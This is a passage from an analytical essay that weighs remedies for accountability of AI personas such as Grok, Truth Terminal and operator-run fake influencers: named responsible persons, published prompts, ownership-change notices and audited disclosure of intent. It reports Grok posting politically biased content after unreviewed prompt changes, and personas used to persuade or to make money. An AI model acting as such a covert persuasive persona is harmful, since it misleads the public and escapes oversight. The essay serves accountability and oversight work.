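Most cases so far do not fit the argument. Ayrey approved the GOAT post, and in May 2025 somebody at xAI wrote the line about South Africa. The public did not know who wrote it, but a person was still responsible. Operators also have a reason to exaggerate a persona's autonomy, because it can be a selling point, as it was for Truth Terminal, and the exaggeration later serves as an excuse.

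### What four remedies would have caught

Each account could have a named person who answers for its posts. This would have made little difference for Truth Terminal, whose creator is well known. At xAI, it would have given the public someone to question in May, even if the employee who changed the prompt stayed anonymous.

The rule would matter most for Hart, Foster and the TikTok avatars, whose operators hid their identities. They would probably have given false names, so platforms would have to check identities. OnlyFans did, and it removed Foster's account, but the operator moved to Fanvue. One strict platform is therefore not enough. Platforms could keep the names private and release them only under a court order, which would protect the Venezuelan journalists behind "El Pana" and "La Chama" while giving a defamed candidate someone to sue.

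xAI has already tried this remedy by publishing Grok's instructions. In July, the public copy let reporters spot the "politically incorrect" line before the worst posts appeared, but it did not include another line that xAI later blamed. Willison suggests updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. That would also have exposed the change in May, unless whoever bypassed the review could also have bypassed publication.

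Even a complete copy of a model's instructions would not show what it learned in training. Truth Terminal's character comes largely from Ayrey's transcripts, which he used as a diary, and few operators would publish theirs. The instructions would also not reveal the search for Musk's posts if none of them caused it. For Hart there was nothing to publish, because a person wrote the captions.

A rule requiring notice when ownership changes would have told Miquela's followers in 2021 that Dapper Labs had bought the company behind the character. It would also tell Truth Terminal's followers when the planned non-profit takes over. But Grok's politics changed repeatedly under the same owner, so the rule would not have covered those changes.

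A rule about legal ownership would also miss other changes of control. In October 2024 hackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to promote their own memecoin, and he needed three days to get it back. Hackers would not file a notice of such a change, but platforms can show some signs of one themselves, as X did when it listed the seven earlier names of the account that reused Foster's pictures.

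Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found in an experiment that disclosing a chatbot's intent halved its persuasive effect. Because an operator can describe its aim misleadingly, they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare the declared aim with the operator's instructions and payments, and with what the persona publishes.

The Times test shows how to check the last of these. xAI described Grok as politically neutral, and 41 questions were enough to cast doubt on that. Unlike published instructions, such a test can detect opinions that come from training. It would probably have missed the May incident, which lasted only hours. An honest disclosure in the GOAT case would have needed constant updating, because the project's financial interest in the coin grew as traders sent more of it.

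The student behind Hart is unlikely to have declared that he wanted money from Trump supporters, and an auditor could not have checked an operator nobody had identified. Disclosure of intent therefore depends on first identifying who runs the account. To check private replies, an auditor would also have to read the operator's logs or pose as a follower and ask the persona about the election.
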